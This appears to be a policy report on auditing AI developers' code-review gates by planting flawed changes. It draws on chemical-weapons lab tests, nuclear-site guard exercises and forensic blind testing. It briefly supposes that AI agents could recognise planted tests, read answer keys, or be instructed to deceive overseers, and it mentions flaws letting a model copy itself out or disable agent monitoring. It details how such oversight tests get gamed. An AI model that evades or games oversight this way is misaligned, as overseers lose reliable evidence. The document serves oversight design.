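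Inspectors can look for this by comparing catch rates for flaws written by different people. Suppose the developer's team and the embedded evaluators each write 15 flaws from the same classes, and approvers catch 14 of the team's but only 8 of the evaluators'. If both sets were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. The gap doesn't prove bad faith, because the evaluators may write less clearly, but it is a good reason to have different people write the next set.

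Some draws won't suit the gate. For example, a gate that handles only chip-level code has no experimental results to falsify. The authors must therefore be able to ask for another draw, but a developer could abuse redraws to avoid the flaw classes its approvers are bad at catching. The inspectorate should limit the number of redraws and record which classes the authors rejected.

This design seems the best available, but it requires a lot of trust between rivals. Chinese officials would have to accept that people with American clearances wrote fair flaws for an American developer, and American officials would have to accept the reverse. Adding an author from a country that both sides trust would help if both would let that person see the designs. If they won't, they need a different kind of test that contains nothing secret.

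### Reference packages and in-stream tests

A *reference package* is an artificial set of changes that contains no secrets and is the same for every developer. The inspectorate might build a small imaginary AI project with its own code, data and experimental records, and write 60 changes to it, some of them flawed. After the test, officials from every country can read every line and argue about whether the scoring was fair. Since every developer gets the same flaws, a gap between two developers' catch rates can't come from one set being harder.

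Approvers will recognise the package at once because it isn't their project, so it measures how well they review when they know someone is watching. OPCW's tests have had a similar weakness. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from an exercise at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that test samples at the time were labelled as either the sample or the blank, which is the same material without added chemicals. Real samples came in three unlabelled containers holding the sample, a blank and a control.

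Reference material also becomes predictable. *A review of spiking chemicals* (Johnson and Norman, 2017) identified the chemicals that came up repeatedly in OPCW's first 40 tests. One of them, thiodiglycol, which mustard gas leaves behind when it breaks down, was also in the more recent 56th, 57th and 58th tests. Such repetition does little harm in chemistry, because a laboratory that learns to recognise every common trace of a chemical weapon has learned much of the job. But nobody can write a similar list of everything that might be wrong with a change to an AI system. Inspectors should therefore retire a reference package after one use, especially as developers' AI assistants may learn the answers once the package is public.

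New packages bring back the problem of unequal difficulty. Eleven laboratories were regular participants in both the 57th and 58th OPCW tests, which each had seven added chemicals. Together, the laboratories scored on 57% of the chemicals in the first test and 75% in the second. They may have improved in the half year between tests, or the second test may have been easier, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. An inspectorate could keep a few changes secret and include them in every new package as a fixed basis for comparison.

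An *in-stream test* plants flaws among a developer's real changes. It works best as a *blind test*, in which approvers don't know which changes are planted or that a test is running. The approvers work through their usual queue, using their own tools on their own system. This makes the test much closer to everyday review, but its results are much harder to compare between developers. A catch rate of 80% at one developer and 60% at another may only mean that the flaws planted at the second were subtler.

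OPCW also runs something close to an in-stream test. When it sends a designated laboratory real samples, it includes control samples containing known chemicals. Since 2016, OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) have allowed a laboratory to receive an A in the next proficiency test without taking it, if the laboratory identifies these chemicals correctly, writes a satisfactory report and does at least as much work as a proficiency test requires. Together, laboratories on the August 2024 list had earned at least ten A's this way in the six tests since 2021. An AI inspectorate could similarly excuse a developer from the next reference package after a good in-stream result.

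Reference packages are still worth keeping, because each kind of test helps to check the other. If approvers catch 90% of the flaws in the reference package and 50% in-stream, they have the skill but are probably overloaded or not looking. If they catch 50% in the package and 90% in-stream, the in-stream flaws may have been too easy, or someone may have leaked them. This second pattern can also be innocent, because people review familiar code better. Inspectors should become suspicious if one developer has a much larger gap between the two rates than the others.

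### Making and planting one flaw

In this invented example, the flaw drawn is an evaluation script that lets test data leak into training. The flaw writers write a change that looks like an improvement to record-keeping. Whenever the script tests a model, it now saves each question with the correct answer, so that engineers can study the model's mistakes. It saves them in a folder that the next training run will read.

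The people who write the flaws first describe the harm in a form that someone else can check, such as "The next model will train on all 500 questions, with correct answers, from the test of whether it refuses dangerous requests." This is better than "contaminates the data" because it specifies what will go wrong and how badly.

They then have to confirm that the flaw is real. They train two small models, one with the change and one without, on computers with no connection to the developer's main system. If, for example, the model with the leak answers 94% of the test's questions correctly and the other answers 71%, but both get about 71% on new questions of the same kind, the leak has made the test useless. If there is no gap, perhaps because a later filter removes the leaked questions, an approver who lets the change through has made no mistake. One of the Linux patches from Minnesota had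 this problem.

The OPCW Secretariat must also assess the stability, quality and validity of the samples before it draws conclusions about a laboratory. Under OPCW's 1997 rules, the laboratory that prepared the samples gets its A grade only if the samples meet written requirements.

Next, in a pilot, five engineers who don't work at that approval gate and have promised to keep quiet review the change with the tools and time an approver would have. If all five see the problem within a minute, the flaw is too easy for inspectors to learn much from it. If none finds it, the authors should check that the approver will have enough information, which here means she can look up what the training run reads. They shouldn't discard the flaw just because it is hard to find, since real flaws can be too. The pilot can identify only extreme cases, because if three of the five find the flaw, the true catch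 rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The whole procedure also needs a trial period. OPCW ran seven exercises and a trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024, and its next test, on ricin, was still a trial, according to OPCW (2026). An AI inspectorate can't take ten years over trials, but it could run its first round or two without consequences for the developers and use them to find out which flaws don't work.

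Before planting the flaw, its writers define what counts as a catch. In this case, the approver must say that the saved answers can reach the training data, or point to the folder. Refusing the change because it "stores too much" wouldn't count. The answer key also needs a category for other real defects that approvers find. The OPCW has a similar category for chemicals that are really in the sample but earn no points, such as impurities in the chemicals its chemists added.

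An approver may also write to the AI agent that supposedly made the change and ask what the folder is for. The developer's control team should have answers ready that fit an honest mistake, such as "It's for error analysis." If she asks which programs read the folder, she should get the true list, because a good approver would ask for it. The developer shouldn't have its real AI agent write these replies, because that would mean instructing an AI system to deceive the people who oversee it, which is a bad thing for it to practise.

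The control team puts the change into the queue with an ordinary author label, at an ordinary time of day. It also activates the stop that will keep the change out of training. If that stop fails once in 1,000 uses, and approvers around the world let through 200 seeded changes a year, one will reach training about every five years. Adding a second stop that fails just as rarely, for unrelated reasons, would lengthen this to about 5,000 years. But if both stops use the same list of seeded changes, both will let through any change that someone forgets to list.

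The authors can also make the flaw less dangerous in advance. They could replace the 500 real questions with 500 decoys in the same style, so that the real test survives even if every other safeguard fails. The fictional guns that airports show their screeners are safe for a similar reason. The decoys must be convincing enough that an approver who opens the file doesn't notice the substitution.

### Taking the flaw out again

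The control team should withdraw the change soon after the approver decides. If she approved it, other engineers may start to rely on the new script. If she refused it, an AI agent may try to repair it and submit it again. The team can give a routine explanation, such as "replaced by a later version", until the test is over and the inspectors can tell her the truth.

Deleting the original flawed change is easier than finding everything derived from it. While the change waited in the queue, a colleague may have copied ten lines of it into her own work, or an AI agent may have read it and imitated it elsewhere. Developers may also use records of their own engineering to train coding models, and a flawed change with an approval attached would teach a model that such changes are fine. The control team therefore has to search for copies and keep both the change and the discussion about it out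 of any future training data.

The developer can use digital fingerprints to show that the planted flaws have been removed. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The control team records the fingerprints of the affected files before planting and compares them with the fingerprints after removal, allowing for genuine changes in between. It also searches the logs for any job that opened the planted code. One person from the company and one from outside it then sign the result. These checks would not find a copy that someone rewrote in different words, so the signers should list the searches made and not promise that nothing remains.

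### If a seeded change runs

Suppose both stops fail and the script saves the real questions into the folder. If someone notices within an hour, the developer can halt the training run and restart from the last copy of the model saved before the leak. The developer loses some computing time and has to report the leak to the inspectorate.

If nobody notices for two months, the developer may have a finished model that trained on the answers, and perhaps other models that learned from its output. No one can reliably make a model forget specific material, so the developer must either retrain from a clean copy or write a new safety test and re-examine every affected model. If the developer has already released one of these models, inspectors will have caused the public to use a model that passed its safety test by memorising it.

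The political damage could be worse, because the host state might accuse the inspectorate of sabotage and suspend all testing. A developer could also try to blame inspectors for a defect of its own. This is another reason to keep a signed record of every planted change, so that inspectors can show they didn't plant the defect.

Some flaws are too dangerous to plant in-stream. A change that would let a model copy itself out of the developer's computers, or switch off the monitoring of its agents, could do irreversible harm within minutes if it ran. Inspectors should put such flaws only in reference packages, on isolated machines. Approvers will then face the most dangerous kinds of flaw only when they know they are being tested, so their catch rate for these flaws in routine work will remain unknown.

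## Who holds the answer key and how cheating is prevented

Catching a planted flaw proves little if somebody described it to the approver beforehand. In 2003, guards at an American nuclear weapons plant knew details of a security exercise in advance, and this was discovered only because they did too well.

### Leaked tests at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium, so its guards practise defending it against mock attacks. A live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the simulations. On June 26, 2003, the guards defeated all four staged attacks, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry.

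According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain events which attack was beginning. Both guards denied that seeing the simulations had affected what they did. After the first attack, the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower ranks. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

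Nobody can say how many of the four wins the leak caused, because the simulations may have been too pessimistic. The site did not get the realistic data it had wanted for its security plan.

An AI inspectorate could use its pilot results to raise the same kind of alarm. Suppose engineers in the pilots caught about half the flaws, and the approvers then catch 19 of 20. Approvers who were no better than the pilot engineers would do that well about once in 50,000 tests. The approvers may be better because they know their own gate, so the inspectors should investigate before accusing anyone. A developer that leaked only two or three flaws would not set off this alarm.

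The inspector general's staff also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit, parked trucks where guards could use them as cover, and replaced weaker guards with the best-prepared ones. Sometimes six or seven extra armed guards were on standby. Some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registers a hit, for example by putting the batteries in backwards.

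The investigators believed these witnesses but found no documents to support them. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied leaking anything. They said they trained guards to defend the plant's weakest points, which the exercises also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. A developer accused of coaching its approvers could offer the same defense, and it might be true. Wackenhut had also helped to plan the exercises, and the inspector general asked the department to reconsider whether one company should both plan a test and take it.

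A test leaked again nine years later. In July 2012, three protesters broke into Y-12 and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, and the Energy Department sent inspectors to examine the guards. On August 29, the night before guards were due to take a written test, one inspector found a copy with the answers in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. The inspectors rewrote the test before giving it, so the leak didn't affect any scores.

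The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test got into the car:

1. The inspectors emailed the encrypted test to a few people they had named "Trusted Agents" and asked whether the questions were accurate for Y-12. Some of these people worked for B&W, the company that ran the plant.
2. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, by then called WSI, who was not a Trusted Agent.
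3. The manager sent it to two officers. One of them returned comments, then announced some revised "job knowledge questions" at a daily meeting and emailed them to the shift captains.
4. At least two captains passed the questions on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

The officer warned in the email that it would not be good for the questions "to be left lying around". The inspector general did not believe supervisors' claim that they hadn't noticed the heading that identified the document as a test. WSI dismissed the officer for being less than truthful about a second version of the email, which was missing part of the warning. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that WSI also lost its contract to guard Y-12.

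The inspectors needed somebody to check that the questions suited the site, and the government's own security official at Y-12 thought this wasn't his job. The test therefore went to the company it was meant to examine, which didn't have to break the encryption. An AI inspectorate would likewise need a developer's engineers to check that its flaws suited that developer. It could show each engineer a single flaw, in person, on a computer that can't forward it. After the leak, the Energy Department's inspectors similarly blocked email forwarding and, at least once, checked a test face to face.

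### Sending tests to the best reviewers

A manager who suspects that a change is a test can cheat by giving it to the best approver, even without knowing the answer. Managers at Y-12 did much the same thing when they swapped in their best guards.

American medical laboratories have detailed rules against cheating on accuracy tests. Several times a year, they receive samples whose contents the test's organisers know, usually five for each kind of analysis. A laboratory must normally get at least 80% right. For blood-group typing, where an error can kill a patient, it must get 100%. If it fails two tests in a row, or two out of three, it may have to stop offering that analysis.

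The laboratories know which samples are tests, so they may be tempted to take special care with them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to test these samples the same way as patients' specimens. The usual staff must do the work, and they must not repeat an analysis more often than they would for a patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies the laboratories, explains in *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* that a laboratory with several sites may not discuss results between them before the deadline. The laboratory also may not send any part of a sample to another laboratory for an analysis that it is certified to do itself. An appeals decision from the Department of Health and Human Services notes that a laboratory must also document every step of its handling of the samples.

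New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, warns that laboratories can lose their certificates for at least a year if they send samples elsewhere. Their directors and owners may also be barred from directing or owning any laboratory for two years.

Such penalties can discourage honesty. In 2012, Ohio State University's medical centre told regulators that it had inadvertently sent test samples to another laboratory. The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter, reported that CMS responded that it would revoke the centre's certificate unless the centre appealed. Later that year, Congress gave the agency more discretion. Under guidance from CMS (2015), a laboratory that intentionally sends samples elsewhere "may" lose its certificate, rather than "will", as in the older rule. An AI inspectorate should treat a developer that reports its own leak much more leniently than one that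 hides it.

Inspectors would already be checking the assignment records for signs that lenient approvers get too many changes, and they could use the same records to check whether the developer is sending suspected tests to its best approvers. Suppose that a developer's five best approvers normally handle a sixth of all changes, but 9 of the 20 seeded changes went to them. If the usual system had assigned the changes, those five would get nine or more only about 0.3% of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a rule that sends difficult changes to senior staff, so the inspectors should compare the seeded changes with real ones of similar difficulty.

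To stop managers from adding standby guards, Wackenhut took a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. An inspectorate could similarly copy the duty roster and the assignment rules without warning, then plant its flaws before anyone could change either.

### Blind cases in a Houston crime laboratory

Managers can't give tests special treatment if they don't recognise them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has planted invented cases among its real ones since September 2015. In 2025 it submitted more than 300 blind cases and checks, according to charts in its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

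*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre's quality division, which is separate from the analysts, creates a fake drunk-driving case. The staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the seller's label, and put the tubes into a standard police kit. They invent a driver with an online name generator and get a real case number from the police records system. The kit goes to the police property room for a barcode and arrives at the laboratory with the other evidence. A real officer lends his or her name to the case, and the staff tell the officer about it so that he or she is prepared if an analyst calls with a question.

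By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 blind cases and noticed that 51 of them were tests:

| Kind of work | Cases completed | Noticed | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

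(These figures leave out 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew that they were checking a colleague's work blind.)

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers ended up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other got samples of the same drug and saw that their results were almost identical. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

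Analysts may have noticed more tests than they reported. The law journal article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a bet that the centre's director uses to encourage reporting. An analyst who correctly reports a test gets a $10 gift card, and one who is wrong owes the director a dollar. An approver at an AI developer would have less reason to report a test if her employer wanted a high catch rate.

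The analysts' work was satisfactory in every completed case, so Houston's results can't show whether people do better when they recognise a test. An American study in 1977 suggests that they do. Hundl and colleagues report that laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew were tests.

Houston's answer keys were less reliable than its analysts. The quality staff contaminated a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in it. In the firearms section, part of the key was written on the bullets in invisible ink, to show which gun had fired each one. Some of the marks rubbed off, and some bullets were never marked. As a result, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) had to leave out 12 comparisons whose correct answer nobody could determine.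 An inspectorate should store its key separately from the flaws and have a procedure for correcting it.

It should also decide beforehand how to score an evasive answer. In 529 of the firearms comparisons, the two items were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns. The examiners gave no wrong answers, but they called 225 comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory accepted this because it had deliberately made some comparisons hard and its standards allow that conclusion. A stricter marker could have marked the examiners right only 57% of the time. An approver can similarly avoid a decision by putting a change on hold and asking for more information. If the key counts every hold as a catch, a developer can get a perfect score by holding everything.

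Some of Houston's managers also have to know which cases are tests. The staff who load blood tubes into racks get a list so that they can put only one test in each rack. A fingerprint supervisor gets another list so that no examiner sees the same invented person twice. These people keep the test hidden from the analysts, but they could also spoil it. Houston can accept that risk because the laboratory wants to find its own mistakes, whereas an AI developer that faces penalties for failing has more reason to cheat.

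### Where to keep the key

If the inspectorate alone held the answer key, which would be the simplest arrangement, one bribed or hacked inspector could leak every flaw. A developer that failed could also claim that the inspectors had changed the answers afterwards.

A neutral third party, such as a laboratory in a country that both sides trust, has less reason to favour anyone. But giving it the key creates another target for spies, and a key that describes flaws in real changes also reveals something about the developer's designs. The third party could instead store an encrypted copy that it can't read. It could then confirm that nobody had replaced the file, but couldn't leak the contents.

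The password to that file can be split so that no single party can open the file. Suppose the password is 742. A computer picks three random digits, 5, 9 and 8, for the inspectorate and gives the host state's authority 2, 5 and 4. To recover the password, the two parties add each pair of digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. Here, 5 + 2 = 7, 9 + 5 = 14, which gives 4, and 8 + 4 = 12, which gives 2. Either share alone is useless, because every possible password is still equally likely. A real password would be much longer, but the method is the same.

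With only two shares, either party can block the scoring by losing its share or refusing to hand it over. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 solves this by splitting the password into three shares, any two of which recover it. The inspectorate, the host state's authority and a body in a third country could hold one each. This seems the best of these arrangements. The developer's government might want the developer to pass, but it couldn't open the answer key alone or stop the other two holders from opening it. Any two holders could still collude to open the key early.

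Splitting the password protects the file, but people can still leak the flaws they remember. Whoever writes or checks a flaw knows it, so each person should handle as few as possible. If five pairs of people each prepare 4 of the 20 flaws, one person who talks can expose only 4. If the approvers would otherwise catch half of the flaws, that leak raises their catch rate from 50% to 60%. If that person knew all 20, the leak could raise it to 100%.

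The developer's control team must keep every seeded change out of training, so it has to know more than most others do, like its counterpart in a European bank's penetration test. It could store the full list on an isolated machine that checks each approved change before release and alerts the team only if the change is on the list. Each team member would then need to know only the changes they insert.

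### Fixing the answers before the test

Even a well-kept answer key can be disputed unless everyone can check that nobody changed it. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this check possible. It is a published code that fixes a secret's content without revealing it. A *hash function*, the same tool that produces the digital fingerprints described earlier, produces the code. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

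The protocol would have seven steps:

1. **Write the entries.** For each test change, the people preparing the key write down whether it has a flaw, where the flaw is, what counts as a catch, and how to score a hold.
2. **Commit to the key.** They add a long random number to each entry and hash the two together: code = H(entry, random number). The inspectorate publishes the code before the change enters the queue. The entry and its random number go into the locked file.
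3. **Run the test.** The approvers review the changes along with their other work.
4. **Commit to the log.** As soon as an approver decides on any change, the developer's software hashes her name, the time, the decision and her reasons, together with another random number. It sends the code to the inspectorate.
5. **Open the key.** After the last decision, two of the three holders unlock the file. The developer hashes each entry again and compares the result with the published code.
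6. **Open the log.** The developer reveals its records and random numbers for the test changes, and the inspectors check them in the same way. Its records of other changes stay secret.
7. **Score.** The inspectors count the clear catches and misses and send the disputed ones to an adjudicator.

The random numbers keep the developer from guessing the entries. An entry might have only a few thousand plausible contents, and without a random number the developer could hash each of them until one matched the published code. A random number with 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try for each guess at the entry.

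The developer must commit to its log before the key is opened, so that it can't rewrite a miss as a catch. The log codes must also be sent out immediately, because the control team already knows some of the flaws and could otherwise alter the record that evening.

Publishing codes only during tests would warn everyone that a test had begun. The inspectorate could therefore publish the same number every week and use blank entries to fill the unused places. It should open the key and the log on the developer's premises, since both contain design details. (Cryptographic proofs may eventually let outsiders check a score without seeing either.)

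| Attempted fraud | What stops or exposes it |
|---|---|
| The inspectors redefine a catch after seeing the decisions | The new entry doesn't match its published code |
| The inspectors leave out flaws that the approvers caught | They must open every published code, including the blanks |
| The developer works out the key from the codes | The random numbers make guessing hopeless |
| The developer turns a miss into a catch | The new record doesn't match the code sent at the time |
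| The developer "loses" an embarrassing record | A missing record counts as a miss |
| A manager sends suspected tests to the best approvers | The log shows who reviewed each change |
| Somebody tips off an approver in conversation | Nothing in the protocol |
| The flaw is unfair | Nothing in the protocol, though the adjudicator can reject it |

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, a developer could have someone else write the reasons in the approver's name. An embedded evaluator could check for this by watching some approvers at work and comparing what they do with the log.

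### Disputed catches and unfair flaws

In the earlier example of a script that leaks a safety test's answers into training data, the approver must describe the leak or point to the folder that holds the answers. Suppose she refuses the change and writes, "This stores too much, and I don't know who uses the new folder." The developer will call this a catch, because she mentioned the folder. An inspector may reply that she was worried about storage space.

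Such disputes can decide the result. If the approvers clearly caught 14 of the 20 flaws and clearly missed 4, with the other 2 in dispute, the catch rate could be from 70% to 80%. The developer and the inspectorate could each choose one adjudicator, and those two could choose a third. The adjudicators should see only the key entry and the approver's words, without the developer's name or its score so far.

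The adjudicators also need the power to reject a bad flaw, as Houston's contaminated cocaine shows. But a developer will complain only about flaws that its approvers missed. If they caught 16 of 20 and the developer persuades the adjudicators to throw out two of the four misses, the catch rate rises from 80% to 89%, although the approvers did no better. The adjudicators should therefore judge the fairness of every flaw before they learn which ones the approvers caught.

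A spoken tip-off leaves no record, so inspectors have to look for its effects. They could give a random half of the flaws to the control team two weeks before they go into the queue, and the rest on the day. Suppose the approvers catch 11 of the 12 early flaws and only 5 of the 12 late ones. If the extra notice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 1% of the time. This comparison would miss a tip-off as quick as a text message sent on the day. The treaty should also protect employees who report cheating, since the interviews at Y-12 uncovered more than any document did.

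### Keeping the key away from AI agents

The 2012 test at Y-12 leaked because people forwarded an email. At an AI developer, the answer key could leak without anyone forwarding it, because AI agents often have access to the company's code, email, chat and documents. An approver might ask her AI assistant for background on a change, and the assistant might search the company's files, find the control team's notes and tell her about the seeded flaw. No one meant to cheat, but the inspectors would record a catch that isn't evidence of her own review.

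Agents that write real changes might also read the key and learn which flaw classes the inspectors are testing, which would be especially harmful if an agent were badly behaved. The harm could continue after the test if the developer later trained a model on internal records that included the key.

The control team should therefore use paper or isolated computers, keep AI note-takers out of its meetings, and keep the planting dates out of shared calendars. These precautions make realistic flaws harder to write, because AI agents write most of a developer's ordinary code and a change written entirely by hand might stand out. The people who write flaws could use a copy of the same coding model on an isolated computer and erase its records afterwards.

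An assistant might recognise a test even if it never sees the answer key. Houston's analysts recognised about 6% of the blind cases from details such as handwriting, and an assistant that has read every change at a gate could notice much subtler differences. It might tell the approver that a change looks like a test, or it might examine that change more thoroughly than usual. If it recognises 30% of the seeded flaws, and approvers catch 95% of those and 50% of the others, the measured catch rate is 63.5%, while the rate for real flaws of the same difficulty is 50%.

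Before a test, inspectors could show an isolated copy of the assistant equal numbers of planted and ordinary changes and ask which are planted. If it is right about 80% of the time, the planted flaws are too easy to recognize and need more work. A result near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, because the copy might not report every planted change it detects.

Approvers could also record, after each decision, whether they or their assistant had suspected a test, and inspectors could score those changes separately. Approvers must still refuse any flaw they find, because letting a real defect through on the assumption that it is a test is a very serious mistake. A small reward for correct guesses would encourage reporting, as it did in Houston, but Hundl and colleagues found that it also made analysts unusually conscious of the programme. An inspectorate that wants approvers to forget about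 the test should probably thank them for their reports without paying them.

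## How many flaws to plant and what pass mark to set

Suppose nobody leaks the answer key and the approvers catch 18 of 20 seeded flaws. The developer can truthfully report a catch rate of 90%. But approvers who catch 75% of such flaws in the long run would sometimes catch 18 by luck, and approvers who catch 98% in the long run would sometimes catch 18 or fewer.

Statisticians express this doubt with a confidence interval. For 18 flaws caught out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true catch rate were below 68%, approvers would have less than a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and if it were above 99%, they would have less than a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer.

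That range makes a large difference to the estimate of how many genuine flaws got through. Suppose the same approvers stopped 90 genuine flaws last year, and the seeded flaws were exactly as hard to catch as the genuine ones. If the approvers catch 90% of flaws, there were 100 genuine flaws and 10 got through. If they catch 68%, about 42 got through, and if they catch 99%, about one did.

Planting more flaws narrows the interval slowly. Catching 90 of 100 planted flaws gives an interval of about 82% to 95%, and catching 180 of 200 gives about 85% to 94%.

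### Tests that allow no misses

An inspectorate may only need to know that the catch rate is above some minimum. If approvers catch each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, they catch all *n* flaws with probability *p*^*n*. At a catch rate of 90%, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. So if approvers catch 29 out of 29, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because 0.9^28 is 5.2%.

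The same reasoning gives the number of flaws for other minimum rates. If the inspectorate allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss, so it needs more flaws:

| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Aircraft engineers use this method to check whether an inspection technique finds cracks of a given size. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* calls it the "29 out of 29" method and lists several objections. A technique that finds 99.5% of cracks still fails the test about one time in seven, and one that finds 97.6% fails about half the time. Passing supports a claim of only 90%, even for a technique that never misses a crack.

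An engineer who misses one crack in 29 must find at least the next 17 to reach 45 out of 46. Allowing these extra cracks makes the test easier than it looks. Someone whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the first test and a further 2.5% chance of missing one crack and then finding the next 17. This brings the chance of a wrong pass to 7.2%, not 5%. An inspectorate that wants to allow extra flaws after early misses must write that into the rule beforehand and calculate the odds for the whole procedure.

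According to AFGROW, engineers now prefer to measure how the chance of detection rises with crack size. Flaws in AI changes have no obvious size, but inspectors could use the share of pilot engineers who found each flaw as a rough substitute. They could then see whether approvers catch nearly all the flaws that four of five pilot engineers found, and how quickly the catch rate falls for harder ones.

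### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Any pass mark can fail a good approval process or pass a bad one. Suppose the agreement requires approvers to catch at least 26 of 30 flaws. A process that truly catches 90% will fail about 18% of the time, and one that truly catches 70% will pass about 3% of the time. This table compares that rule with two others:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing "29 of 29" | Chance of passing "26 of 30" | Chance of passing "87 of 100" |
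|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 26% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 88% |
| 95% | 23% | 98% | over 99% |

With a fixed number of flaws, moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires planting more flaws, as the last two columns show.

The nuclear industry has faced the same choice in testing people who use ultrasound to look for cracks in reactor welds. Candidates inspect pieces of metal, some of which contain cracks that the examiners know about. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculates the chance of passing at several pass marks. If candidates must find 4 cracks out of 5, someone who finds only half of all cracks passes almost one time in five. Requiring 5 out of 5 cuts that to 3%, but a candidate who finds 95% of cracks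 then passes only 77% of the time. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, the candidate who finds half of all cracks passes about 5% of the time, and the one who finds 95% passes 99% of the time.

A good developer that fails loses time and money, but when a bad one passes, the risk falls on everyone else, most of whom had no say in it. IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, which suggests that the agreement should accept more wrong failures than wrong passes.

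A pass mark can be too strict. Under "29 of 29", which requires approvers to catch all 29 planted flaws, 77% of developers whose approvers catch 95% of flaws would fail, so governments would soon stop taking failures seriously. Developers would also have more reason to cheat if good review gave them little chance of passing.

Retests make a strict pass mark easier to accept, but they can also undo its strictness. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports that in ultrasonic tests simulating field work, experienced and certified inspectors rarely had a pass rate above 50% on the first attempt, and many needed several attempts. If earlier failures don't count, less skilled inspectors can pass by retaking the test. Someone who finds half of all cracks has a 46% chance of passing within three tries when the test requires finding at least four cracks out of five.

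The inspectorate should therefore add the results of a second test to those of the first instead of replacing them. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for this kind of sampling in audits and inspections (ISO, 2022) describes a two-stage scheme. A small first sample can lead to a quick decision, so inspectors spend more effort only on developers whose first result is unclear.

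### How nuclear inspectors decide how much to check

Before planting any flaws, an inspectorate has to choose which approval gates to test. If a developer has 50 gates, testing all of them may be impractical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem with containers of uranium and plutonium.

IAEA inspectors start from a *significant quantity*, which the agency defines as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. If a store has 50 containers with 2 kg each, a thief needs to empty four of them to get that much. The inspectors choose how likely they want to be to find at least one of the four, then work out how many containers to measure.

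The approximation they use is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), rounded up,

where *N* is the number of containers, *d* is the number that the thief must have emptied, and *β* is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. To see where this comes from, suppose inspectors check a random *n* of the *N* containers. Each emptied container escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the escapes were independent, all *d* would escape with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula. For the plutonium store, a 90% chance of selecting at least one emptied container requires 22 measurements.

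For gates, let *d* be the number where approvers are rubber-stamping. If 5 of 50 gates are rubber-stamped and the inspectorate wants a 90% chance of including at least one, it should test 50 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)) = 18.5, or 19 gates. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. For 50 gates, they give these numbers:

| Rubber-stamped gates | Gates to test for a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
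|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

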